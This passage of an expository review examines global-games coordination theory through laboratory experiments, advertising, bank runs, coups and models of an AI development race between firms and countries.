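When students saw the exact state, more than three-quarters of them used a cutoff of 18, the lowest at which acting together pays. As signals became more precise, cutoffs moved towards this efficient outcome rather than the risk-dominant one. With a typical signal error of 1, students earned an average of 34.5 tokens a round, more than the 23.6 they would have earned in equilibrium. With an error of 20, they earned slightly less than in equilibrium.

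The stated beliefs help explain why. Students estimated the state fairly well, but they were more optimistic than the equilibrium predicts about their partner's willingness to act when signals were precise, and more pessimistic when signals were noisy. Their beliefs about their partners were close to what other students actually did.

This result goes against the Laplacian belief, which the argument for a unique cutoff depends on. The students seem to have assumed that because they were certain about the facts, they could also be certain about what the others would do.

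Each student kept the same partner throughout, which might have built trust, but Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient play when they changed the pairs every round and kept the signals precise. Coordinating is also easier for two people than for fifteen. The result may not hold in every game, since *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) cites an experiment by Anctil and colleagues in which very precise private signals were not enough to bring players to the efficient outcome.

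Communication can also help, although its form seems to matter. Avoyan (2018), in *Communication In Global Games*, compared four kinds of communication, three with a single round of messages and one with several. In theory, all four should help players equally by letting them coordinate on the highest-payoff outcome instead of the risk-dominant one. In the experiment, several rounds of messages made players significantly better off, while a single round had mixed effects.

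### How much weight people give a public signal

Cornand and Heinemann used a two-player beauty contest to measure how much weight people put on public and private news, which the experiments above did not do. Their 288 participants, mostly students in Strasbourg, played in pairs that changed every period. The computer drew a number, the state, then showed both players the same public signal about it and gave each a private one. Both kinds of signal were equally precise, with errors of up to 10 in either direction.

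Each player then chose a number and lost points as in the original model, with r as the weight on matching the partner. The table gives the average weight that players put on the public signal, using only the second half of the rounds for every r above 0. The main sessions began with r = 0, followed by pure matching (r = 1) and then the mixed games. In the control sessions, pure matching with both signals came last.

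| Weight on matching, r | Equilibrium | Level-2 reasoning | Measured, main sessions | Measured, control sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 56% | 52% | Not tested |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 77% | 82% |

When only the state mattered, players weighed the two signals almost equally, as the model predicts. When they also wanted to match each other, they moved towards the public signal, but less than predicted. At r = 0.5 they should have given it twice as much weight as the private signal, but they gave it only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much. At r = 0.25 their behaviour was not significantly different from the case without any matching. They showed no sign of moving closer to equilibrium with practice in either of these two games.

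The column for level-2 reasoning shows a player's best response if she assumes that her partner is at level 1. A level-1 player ignores her partner and reports her best estimate of the state. In the mixed games, most groups put even less weight on the public signal than a level-2 player would. Cornand and Heinemann therefore conclude that people apply at most about two levels of reasoning. They also show that if everyone reasons at level 2, better public information never reduces welfare in Morris and Shin's 2002 model.

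At r = 1, the state doesn't matter, and both players could coordinate by reporting the public signal. Many did, but enough still used their private signals to prevent full coordination. Groups that saw only the public signal earned an average of about 92 points out of 100, while groups with both signals earned about 77 in the main sessions and 88 in the control sessions. Groups with only private signals earned about 10. The public signal was therefore very valuable to the players, even though they relied on it less than they should have.

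The effect seems to go in the same direction even when people cannot adjust their choice gradually. Cornand and Heinemann cite an earlier experiment by Cornand in which people also gave more weight to the public signal in a speculative-attack game, where they could only choose whether or not to attack.

### Why people rely too little on public news

One possible reason is that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about what others think. Cornand and Heinemann asked players to guess both the state and their partner's guess of it. The correct weight on the public signal is 50% for the state and 75% for the partner's guess. Players who answered near the start of a session put about 49% of the weight on the public signal when guessing the state, but only 57% when guessing their partner's guess. Players who answered after the other games had learned from experience and put 72%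 on it when guessing their partner's guess.

This mistake explains only part of the result. Cornand and Heinemann calculated how much weight each group would have put on the public signal if it had made the mistake but otherwise reasoned without limit. In 22 of the 24 groups, the players put less weight on it than that, so they must also have stopped reasoning early or made some other error.

A more recent experiment separates some of the possible causes. Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, ran a two-player beauty contest with 466 students, most of whom could pay for better private signals. In the main version, r was 0.25 and the public signal was very precise, with a typical error of 1. The available private signals had these errors and costs:

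| Typical error of private signal | Cost in points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 |

With such a good public signal, players should buy the cheapest private signal and almost ignore it. The cheapest signal was the most common purchase, but many students paid 6 points for the signal with an error of 2. If both players buy that signal, each should give it about 16% of the weight, but the students who bought it gave it much more. Students who only had to estimate the state, however, weighed their signals roughly correctly.

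When the public signal was poor, with a typical error of 15, the students relied mostly on their private signals and came close to equilibrium, so they weren't just splitting the weight evenly out of habit. The bias remained even when they played against a computer that they knew would choose optimally, so it didn't come from worry that their partners would play badly.

The bias shrank when Szkup and Trevino gave each student the best statistical estimate of the partner's private signal. Students who had bought the cheapest signal then weighed their information as the theory predicts, and those who had bought a better one erred less than before. This suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what someone else is likely to have seen.

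Relying too much on private signals barely reduced the students' earnings in the game itself, so they had little incentive to correct it. Buying too much information reduced their earnings considerably more. Students bought less private information when the public signal was better, as Morris and Shin feared traders would, but they still bought more than was worth paying for. These results therefore give only limited support to the fear that good public news will leave people with too little information of their own.

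People may also pay too little attention to an announcement. Szkup and Trevino describe an experiment by Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand in which players chose how to divide their attention between signals, and a signal became more public as more players attended to it. Players gave the more public signal less attention than the theory predicts, which limits how strongly an announcement can move a group. In an earlier experiment, Baeriswyl and Cornand varied the precision of the public signal and found effects in the predicted direction, but weaker than predicted.

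Poor public signals are an exception. Dale and Morgan, whom Szkup and Trevino also cite, found that people tend to give imprecise public signals too much weight. People did not make this mistake in Szkup and Trevino's own sessions with a poor public signal. The experimental results therefore conflict on the case that worried Morris and Shin most, in which a crowd follows a bad announcement.

### Language models as players

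Researchers have started to use language models as players, but the two experiments described here do not test global games. Neither game has a hidden state or private signals about one, so the results cannot show whether language models follow the predicted thresholds or give public signals extra weight. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of identical models play a coordination game, using seven different models in turn. In the main setting, at least three of the five players had to choose the risky action for it to succeed. The experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the public record and in the outcome. As the share of affected players rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. It would have fallen only to 78% if the experimenters had counted the models' original choices, so most of the drop came directly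 from the reversals. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had pairs of models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. With public messages, 42.5% of games ended in war, compared with 65% without them. But players could read a message only in the next period, and 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first period. Almost all of the reduction therefore came before any model had read a message, perhaps because the models expected to communicate or because their instructions were different. Liu and colleagues' game does reward coordination, but in a single period of Chupilkin's game, attacking is better whatever the other player does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Players have a reason to hold back only because the game may continue.

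## What evidence is there outside the laboratory?

An experimenter can show one group of players a signal in public, give another group the same signal in private, and compare what they do. Outside the laboratory, an announcement nearly always gives people new information as well as letting them know that others have heard it, and hardly anyone records what people had already learned privately. Officials also tend to speak when things are already getting worse, so some of what follows an announcement would have happened without it.

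The most useful studies examine cases where publicity varies more than information does, or where some people have more reason than others to care what everyone else is doing.

### Advertising to a shared audience

A viewer learns the same thing about a beer from a commercial whether one million households are watching or ten million. But someone watching a popular programme also knows that many other people are seeing the commercial. Chwe reasoned that this should matter to companies that sell what he calls "social" goods, which a person is more likely to buy when more other people do. These companies should be willing to pay more for one large audience than for several small ones with the same total number of viewers.

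His data cover 119 brands that advertised on the three main American networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He counted 18 of them as social: thirteen beers, two computer brands, a pizza chain, a winemaker and the US Army.

| Type of brand | Number of brands | Average audience (million households) | Average cost per thousand households |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social brands | 18 | 7.1 | $10.20 |
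| Beer | 13 | 7.3 | $10.50 |
| Computers | 2 | 5.4 | $9.50 |
| All other brands | 101 | 5.6 | $5.40 |
| Deodorant | 6 | 5.6 | $5.20 |
| Cameras and film processing | 2 | 6.9 | $10.70 |
| Shaving products | 2 | 7.8 | $9.70 |

The social brands appeared on more popular programmes and paid almost twice as much per household. A brewer could have bought about twice as many viewings for the same money by advertising the way deodorant makers did. The five social brands that weren't beers also paid about $9.50 per thousand households on average, so beer alone doesn't explain the difference.

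Chwe found a similar pattern at the Super Bowl, the American football final, which has one of the largest television audiences in the United States. Between 1989 and 2000 it carried 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. One advertiser was Monster.com, a job-listing site that job seekers and employers each find useful only if the other group uses it. The company also bought time during a television interview with Monica Lewinsky, which other advertisers reportedly avoided. Chwe takes this as a sign that the company wanted a huge shared audience rather than the prestige of the Super Bowl.

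The main rival explanation is that popular programmes attract the viewers advertisers most want. Brewers, for example, want to reach young men, who are expensive to reach on television. In *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets* (2022), Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues found that television outlets charge less per viewing when their audience watches a lot of television, and argue that this helps explain why younger and more male audiences cost more to reach. Another possibility is that advertisers want to avoid paying for the same viewer twice. Two programmes with 5 million viewers each may share many of them, whereas one programme with 10 million reaches 10 million different people. Chwe could examine both explanations because Nielsen, which measured the audiences, also had figures on who watched each programme and how many households each campaign reached.

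Some of his figures favour the first of them. Camera and razor companies paid about as much as brewers to advertise goods that he did not count as social, and computer companies paid high prices for fairly small audiences. He admits that his classification is "fairly ad hoc", and the prices are Nielsen's estimates rather than contract prices. Makers of social goods clearly paid more, but it is less clear how much of the extra they paid because viewers would know that others were watching.

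### Northern Rock

In September 2007, Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered the country's first run by ordinary depositors since the nineteenth century. The run began just after the public learned that the Bank of England was going to help.

Northern Rock had been in trouble for a month before its depositors ran. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) describes how ordinary deposits made up only 23% of what the bank owed, and how it had borrowed much of the rest in financial markets. The market for short-term loans froze on August 9. The bank's managers told their regulators within days, and officials then looked privately for a buyer. At 8.30 pm on Thursday, September 13, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had received emergency support. The official announcement came at 7 the next morning, and long queues began to form that day, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury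 Fifth Report*. The bank's website also collapsed. Customers withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). GlobalCapital's *Old Money* reports that the run stopped after the government announced on Monday evening that it would guarantee the deposits.

Depositors learned from the news that their bank could no longer borrow on its own, but also that the central bank would lend to it, which should have reassured them. Mayes, in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*, argues that in theory the run should never have happened, because depositors had this support and deposit insurance. But the insurance fully covered only the first £2,000, and then 90% of the rest up to a total of £35,000. Someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300, and anyone with more had no protection for the excess. Shin therefore thinks that depositors had a very strong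 incentive to withdraw once a run began, and these figures support his view.

Depositors who saw the BBC report also knew that other customers were seeing it, and television then showed them the queues. Withdrawals don't seem to have depended on standing in a queue. Between the end of 2006 and the end of 2007, money in branch accounts fell by 46%, while money in postal, telephone, internet and offshore accounts fell by 56%. Customers who never visited a branch could still see the queues on television, but they may also have had weaker ties to the bank.

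All the depositors learned about the emergency loan and learned that everyone else knew about it at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the run came from each. The success of the guarantee doesn't settle the question either. It protected depositors from losses caused by bad loans and from losses caused by other people's withdrawals, so it would have stopped either kind of run.

The order of events fits the theory that a rescue can alarm people by revealing weakness. John McFall, who chaired the parliamentary committee, compared the Bank of England's actions to shouting fire in a crowded cinema. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, replied that the law prevented it from lending in secret and that he would have preferred a quick takeover before any announcement, as *King questioned over Northern Rock debacle* reports. A takeover would have changed both what depositors learned about Northern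 Rock and what they learned about each other.

Shin argues that an earlier run, by financial institutions, did the real damage. Between June and December 2007, Northern Rock's wholesale funding, mostly short- and medium-term loans from such lenders, fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion. He doubts that this was mainly a coordination failure, because the lenders were pulling back from the whole market. A lender that has lost money elsewhere may have to reduce its risks, and will then refuse to renew a loan even if it is certain all the others will renew theirs. Northern Rock was especially exposed because its assets were 58 times its common equity, the money its owners had at stake. Shin accepts that lenders' fears about each other can make any such withdrawal worse.

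### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served many American technology start-ups, announced on March 8, 2023 that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. It failed two days later. Jane Fraser, the chief executive of Citigroup, called the run a "complete game changer" because of social media, although Fortune (2023) noted that little data supported such claims at the time.

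Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tried to measure social media's role in bank runs using millions of tweets about listed American banks. They estimate that rising interest rates had reduced the value of SVB's assets by about 12%, which was close to the median for the banks they studied, so asset losses alone can't explain why SVB was the first target. Losses are more dangerous at a bank with many deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, because uninsured depositors have a reason to leave early. SVB's customers were also unusually well connected to each other, both on Twitter and through their investors.

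A Twitter user explained many of SVB's problems in a series of posts on January 18. Few people shared the posts until the run, when users retweeted the first one more than a thousand times. By then, depositors had also learned from the bank itself that it needed capital, so we can't tell how much of the run was due to this news and how much to a known weakness becoming common knowledge.

In their main test, Cookson and colleagues ranked banks by how often people had tweeted about them between January 1 and February 15, before talk of runs became widespread. They used these earlier tweets because tweets sent during the run might have been reactions to share prices that were already falling. In the August 2025 version of the paper, banks with high earlier exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run period (6.6 points in the June 2023 draft).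 The effect was greater at banks with large asset losses and many uninsured deposits, and these banks also lost more deposits over the quarter. Twitter therefore seems to have made weak balance sheets more dangerous.

The newer version also finds that heavy attention on Twitter predicted further share losses over the next few hours, especially when users retweeted widely, but that a negative tone did not increase the risk of a run. This is roughly what one would expect if people cared about how many others were watching, but it is consistent with an ordinary spread of news too, because a widely shared tweet informs more people. Some of the news was old. After March 8, users retweeted a January video about missing money at Bank of America 66 times, although the bank had fixed the technical fault behind it within a day.

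Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between banks to identify runs in March 2023. For each of 663 banks, they compared daily net outflows that month with the bank's own record over the previous year, and counted a run when outflows exceeded the average by more than five standard deviations. They found runs at 22 banks between March 9 and March 14. Share prices were only a rough guide to what depositors did, since only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% suffered a run.

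Most of the money withdrawn came from a few large depositors. On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving these banks rose by about 300%, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. The system that handles most small transfers showed almost no sign of a run. If social media mattered, it was probably because it reached company treasurers and investors rather than because it frightened the general public. The technology for moving large sums quickly is also older than Twitter. Cipriani and colleagues cite the 1984 electronic run on Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank.

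Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with worse balance sheets did not. Being listed on the stock market was a strong predictor of a run. Of the 22 banks that suffered runs, 18 (82%) were listed, compared with 37% of all banks in the sample. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that depositors used share prices, which everyone can see, as a signal to coordinate. Most of the outflows from these banks on Friday, March 10, came after regulators announced that SVB had failed.

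Both signals also contained information about the banks' health. A falling share price can reflect what investors know about a bank, and the failure of one bank is a reason to worry about others with similar assets. Listed banks may also have more of the large corporate depositors who moved their money. In his comment on *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Steffen says that researchers still need to separate runs driven by coordination from runs driven by doubts about solvency, and to identify the depositors. The June 2026 revision by Cipriani and colleagues still gives weight to both causes.

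On Sunday, March 12, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, but 19 other banks suffered runs on Monday. The promise did not formally cover their depositors, who still had to guess what the government and the other depositors would do. At Northern Rock, the guarantee covered the people who were queuing, and it stopped the run.

### When other investors' exits are costly

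Mutual funds allow a clearer comparison, because the harm that departing investors do to those who stay varies from fund to fund. An investor who leaves typically gets that day's price for her shares, but the fund may have to sell assets later to pay her, and the remaining investors bear the cost of those sales.

Suppose 100 investors each have $1 in a fund that can sell its assets quickly only at a 10% discount. If 20 of them withdraw their $1, the fund has to sell assets worth about $22 to pay them, and the other 80 have about 97 cents each. If 50 withdraw, the rest have about 89 cents each. At a fund that can sell at full price, they would still have $1 either way. Investors in the first fund therefore have more reason to leave when they expect others to.

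Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff Complementarities and Financial Fragility*, tested this with data on American stock funds. After poor results, investors withdrew more from funds whose assets were hard to sell than from funds whose assets were easy to sell. The difference disappeared at funds that belonged mainly to large investors. This is what one would expect if fear of others' exits drives the difference, because a large investor bears more of the cost of her own withdrawal and has fewer other investors to worry about.

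An alternative explanation is that bad results are a better predictor of future performance for funds with illiquid assets. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang checked this and concluded that it did not explain their findings. Their study is good evidence that investors respond to strategic complementarity, but it doesn't measure the publicity multiplier, because all the investors could see the funds' results.

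### An estimated model of coups

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a global game to records of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The data cover 10,764 country-years, each being one country in one year. A coup attempt took place in 839 of them and succeeded in 376.

In their model, an attempt takes place whenever participants would benefit from its success. People then decide whether to join, in a game like the simple currency peg, with θ as the regime's strength. Participants gain b if the regime falls and lose 1 if it survives. With very small noise, the regime falls whenever θ is below b/(1 + b). If the gain from success is four times the loss from failure, this threshold is 0.8, the same as for the peg with t = 0.2.

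To estimate the model, Baker and colleagues assume that b and θ depend on features of each country, such as its income and political system. The frequency of attempts then reveals the benefits, and the success rate reveals the strength of regimes. But these data can't reveal the size of the private errors, σ. For that, one also has to know how many people took part. No such counts exist for most coups, so Baker and colleagues treat popular coups as having at least 90% participation and conspiracies as having at most 10%:

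| Type of attempt | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Popular | 11 | 71 |

If people's private signals had very little noise, almost everyone would join the coups that succeed and almost no one would join those that fail. Failed coups with many participants and successful ones with few are therefore evidence of noise. The paper's tables put the standard deviation of this noise, σ, at about 1, the same as the standard deviation of regimes' strength around what everyone could predict from the country's circumstances. A person should then give the private signal and that common knowledge equal weight. The paper's text puts σ higher, at about 1.75, for the versions with more country data, which would reduce the private signal's share of the weight from a half to about a quarter.

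Both figures are below the limit of about 2.5 at which the model could have several equilibria. But Baker and colleagues had to assume a unique equilibrium to estimate σ, so this doesn't confirm that real coups have one. The estimate also depends on how they classify coups. A plot that the authorities discover early will be both small and unsuccessful, which may help explain why no conspiracy succeeded. Using 5% and 95% as the participation limits generally gives a larger σ.

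The clearest results concern the benefits of a coup. Attempts were less common in countries that were richer, growing faster or more democratic, and under regimes that had lasted longer. In a simulation, making every country more democratic by one standard deviation reduces the number of coups by about 7%. In the model, the whole reduction comes from smaller benefits from a coup, but this is partly because the model is built so that a regime's strength affects whether an attempt succeeds and not whether anyone makes one. Real plotters presumably consider their chances first.

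The estimates of regimes' strength are less precise, and one has an unexpected sign. Measures meant to protect a government from coups are associated with weaker regimes, so adding more in the simulation raises the number of successful coups by about 15%. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments take these measures because they are already vulnerable. A government therefore can't use the simulation to predict what would happen if it adopted them.

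In a final simulation, people's information is more reliable. The number of coups and their success rate hardly change, but large coups that fail become about 60% less common. This fits the theory, since people with better information are less likely to join a hopeless attempt. However, only three of the 398 coups in the sample for this simulation were large failures.

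## Is acting on AI risk a coordination problem of this kind?

Global games are relevant to AI risk only if the people who could act on it face the same kind of choice as depositors and speculators. The best-known argument that they face this choice compares AI to a fire.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) tries to explain why people put off preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking at most or all important tasks. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.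 In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had reacted independently at the lone student's rate, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups.

Yudkowsky argues that each student was afraid of looking panicky, and so tried to look calm while glancing at the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm ends this by making it common knowledge that people can leave without embarrassment. He considers the alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, so better evidence isn't the reason it works.

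He argued that no sign of advancing AI would work as a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what it meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Even insiders can misjudge how close a technology is. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away.

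MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's closing warning that people who don't act despite this will, in the best case, not act "until it's too late to help much". Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restated the essay's main claim more exactly. She took it to be that no future development in AI will create common knowledge that "freaking out about AGI is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing".

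The argument has four premises:

1. Many people see signs of danger and would act on them if they expected enough others to act.
2. Doubt about the others holds them back more than doubt about the danger.
3. A public signal could remove this doubt even if it added little evidence.
4. No development in AI will provide such a signal in time.

Global games give the most support to the idea that a public signal can affect people's actions more than its evidence alone would. The publicity multiplier measures this effect. Global games also show how doubt about others can keep people from acting even when they are fairly sure of the facts, as in the investment game when θ is a little below ½. But the theory assumes that people want to act when others do, and it can't show that this is true of acting on AI risk.

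The theory also casts doubt on the idea that people will fail to act without an alarm. In the investment game with private signals, the players never have common knowledge that the project is good, yet almost everyone invests once θ is clearly above ½. Disputable signs should therefore delay action rather than prevent it, although the delay alone may do the damage Yudkowsky feared. Morris and Yildiz's work on sudden shocks also suggests that one alarming event might move people to act when a slow build-up of equally bad news would not.

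The smoke experiment has other possible explanations too. A student who sees two calm people may conclude from their behaviour that there is no danger, rather than fear embarrassment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised it since childhood. Everyone knows what to do when one rings, but there is no agreed response to a warning about AI.

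### Three groups with different payoffs

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes AI development as a choice by many actors between restraint and advance. It groups companies, universities and countries together, but warns that this does not show that one model of payoffs fits them all. The table gives plausible payoffs for three groups, based on interpretation rather than measurement.

| | Developers | Officials | Researchers |
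|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Slow down work on more capable models | Back rules that are costly for their own country's industry | Say publicly that the danger is serious |
| Cost of acting alone | Customers, staff and investors go to rivals | Blame for lost investment and for helping rival countries | A reputation for alarmism, perhaps a damaged career |
| Gain from acting together | Less danger, with no loss of position | Less danger, with no laxer country to attract the industry | A more credible warning in which nobody stands out |
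| Private signals | Tests of unreleased models | Confidential briefings, talks with companies | Unpublished results, personal judgment |

Researchers seem to fit the theory best. Speaking up becomes less embarrassing as more people do it, so it has strategic complementarity. Both of the extreme ranges the theory requires are also plausible, since a researcher who was sure that disaster was close would speak whatever others did, and one who was sure that there was no danger would stay silent. However, a researcher who cares only about the result may leave the speaking to others once enough of them are doing it, which would partly offset the complementarity.

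Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers. The panel had sounded surer than its members did when they had to commit to specific predictions. Fear of embarrassment would produce this pattern, but one anecdote from a participant in the debate is weak evidence.

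Researchers, however, speak one after another and hear what earlier ones said, so each statement becomes a public signal to the rest. Early speakers therefore matter more than they would in the investment game, where everyone chooses simultaneously. Similarly, a well-informed large trader matters more when small traders see him move first.

The embarrassment may also have faded since 2017. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, report that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing AI development. Executives who say this openly are evidently not afraid of seeming alarmist, but they may still fear that a rival will press ahead.

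Whether officials face a coordination problem of this kind depends largely on who the others are. Members of one legislature resemble the attackers in a regime-change game, because a bill passes only if enough of them back it, and a member who backs a failed bill makes enemies and gains nothing. But members who stay out get the same protection if the bill passes, so joining is worthwhile only if it brings a separate benefit, such as credit with voters. Governments face a different problem. Costly rules do less harm to a country's industry when other countries have them too, but a government may do better still by staying lax while the others tighten their rules. Governments can also watch each other for years before deciding, whereas the players in the theory cannot wait.

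Developers have the same temptation. A company that slows down loses fewer customers if its rivals slow down too, but if it keeps going while they slow down, it may win the whole market. Developers also don't choose simultaneously. They see and respond to each other's products, though they can't see each other's unreleased models.

### When racing pays most while others pause

If the temptation to race is strong enough, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A public announcement can't make restraint an equilibrium in this game, because a player certain that the other would hold back would still race. This is the most serious objection to treating AI risk as a coordination problem.

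In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the objection applies. In their model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

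Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. The expected payoffs are then:

| One country's payoff | The other keeps to the baseline | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If c is 1, a country gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 by accelerating against a fast one. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if they were cautious. If c is 3, a country gets only 5 instead of 6 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the value of the better chance of being first, and a coordination game if c is greater. That value equals 2 in this example.

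An announcement could still matter in the prisoner's dilemma if it changed what both countries believed about c. A report that convinced them that c was 3 instead of 1 would turn their dilemma into a coordination game. The information in the report would cause this change, and its publicity would matter only afterward. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that a shared assessment of the danger could align the countries' incentives, but that the countries would also need ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments.

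A global game needs some values of c at which caution is the best choice whatever the rival does, and this model has none. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 2 by accelerating too, however large c is, because the rival has already brought about the whole cost. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium even if c is 100. If each country had a slightly noisy private signal of c, there would be an equilibrium in which each held back when its estimate was above 4, since a country at that cutoff would think caution equally likely to gain it 2 or lose it 2. But there would also be an equilibrium in which neither country ever held back.

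This depends on the assumption that a second racing country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues suggest relaxing in future work. If the second country adds half as much danger as the first, caution is each country's best choice whatever the other does when c is above 4. With small private errors, there is then a single cutoff at about 2.67. If the second country adds as much danger as the first, each country's best choice no longer depends on the other's, so there is nothing to coordinate. If it adds more, the choices become strategic substitutes. So whether two countries in this model are in a coordination game depends on how the danger grows with the number of racers, which is a fact about AI that can't be worked out from game theory.

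Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some interim return in each round. Caution can then be sustained even when c is 1, as long as it brings a better interim return than accelerating against a cautious rival does. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an advantage of about 0.11 a round is enough. If the chance is 50%, the advantage has to be 1, so caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

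### Models with room for coordination

The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three ranges as the investment game, at least when each player must be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 each. An unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) against a safe rival and 68(1 − p) against an unsafe one, where p is the maximum risk. A safe player with an unsafe rival gets 5.4. Both players being unsafe is the only equilibrium when p is below about 51.5%, and both being safe is the only one when p is above about 92.1%. Between those values, both are equilibria.

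If each player had a slightly noisy private signal of p, the reasoning from the investment game would give a single cutoff at about 66%. Below that cutoff, two players could each be nearly sure that safety would benefit them both and still choose to be unsafe. Unlike in RAND's model, safety can be the best choice whatever the rival does, because the risk falls on the player who takes it. That assumption may fit an accident that ruins one company, but not a catastrophe that affects everyone.

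Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Two states each choose to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how costly an uncontrolled AI would be, and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possibilities:

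- Both pause, because the cost of catastrophe is so high that racing isn't worthwhile.
- Both race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This happens most easily when the states are almost level.
- Either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the state that is behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

A public statement could help states coordinate on a pause only if each would pause when it trusted the other to do the same. If the state that is behind would take the leader's pause as a reason to race, assuring it that the leader will pause makes it more likely to race.

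Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very harmful. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The model depends on how governments would weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival, and this is indirect evidence about that.

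In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race forever, or they can "pace", which for two firms with equal capability means advancing only as fast as safety does.

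The result again has three ranges. If the danger, measured as an equivalent constant rate of disaster, is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, level firms that pace forever each get a total of 0.40 per unit of current profit, and firms that race get about 0.345. Yet in an example with the same values, a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That is just 1.5% less than it would get by racing, but the difference is enough to keep it racing.

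The firms in this model care only about profit, so their mutual restraint doesn't require altruism. In the middle range, though, pacing survives only if each firm can see the other's progress after a short enough delay to find out fairly soon if the other has sped up. The longest delay that pacing can survive is about seven times as long at a danger of 0.9 as at 0.6, assuming a constant rate of disaster above the safety line and the same other values.

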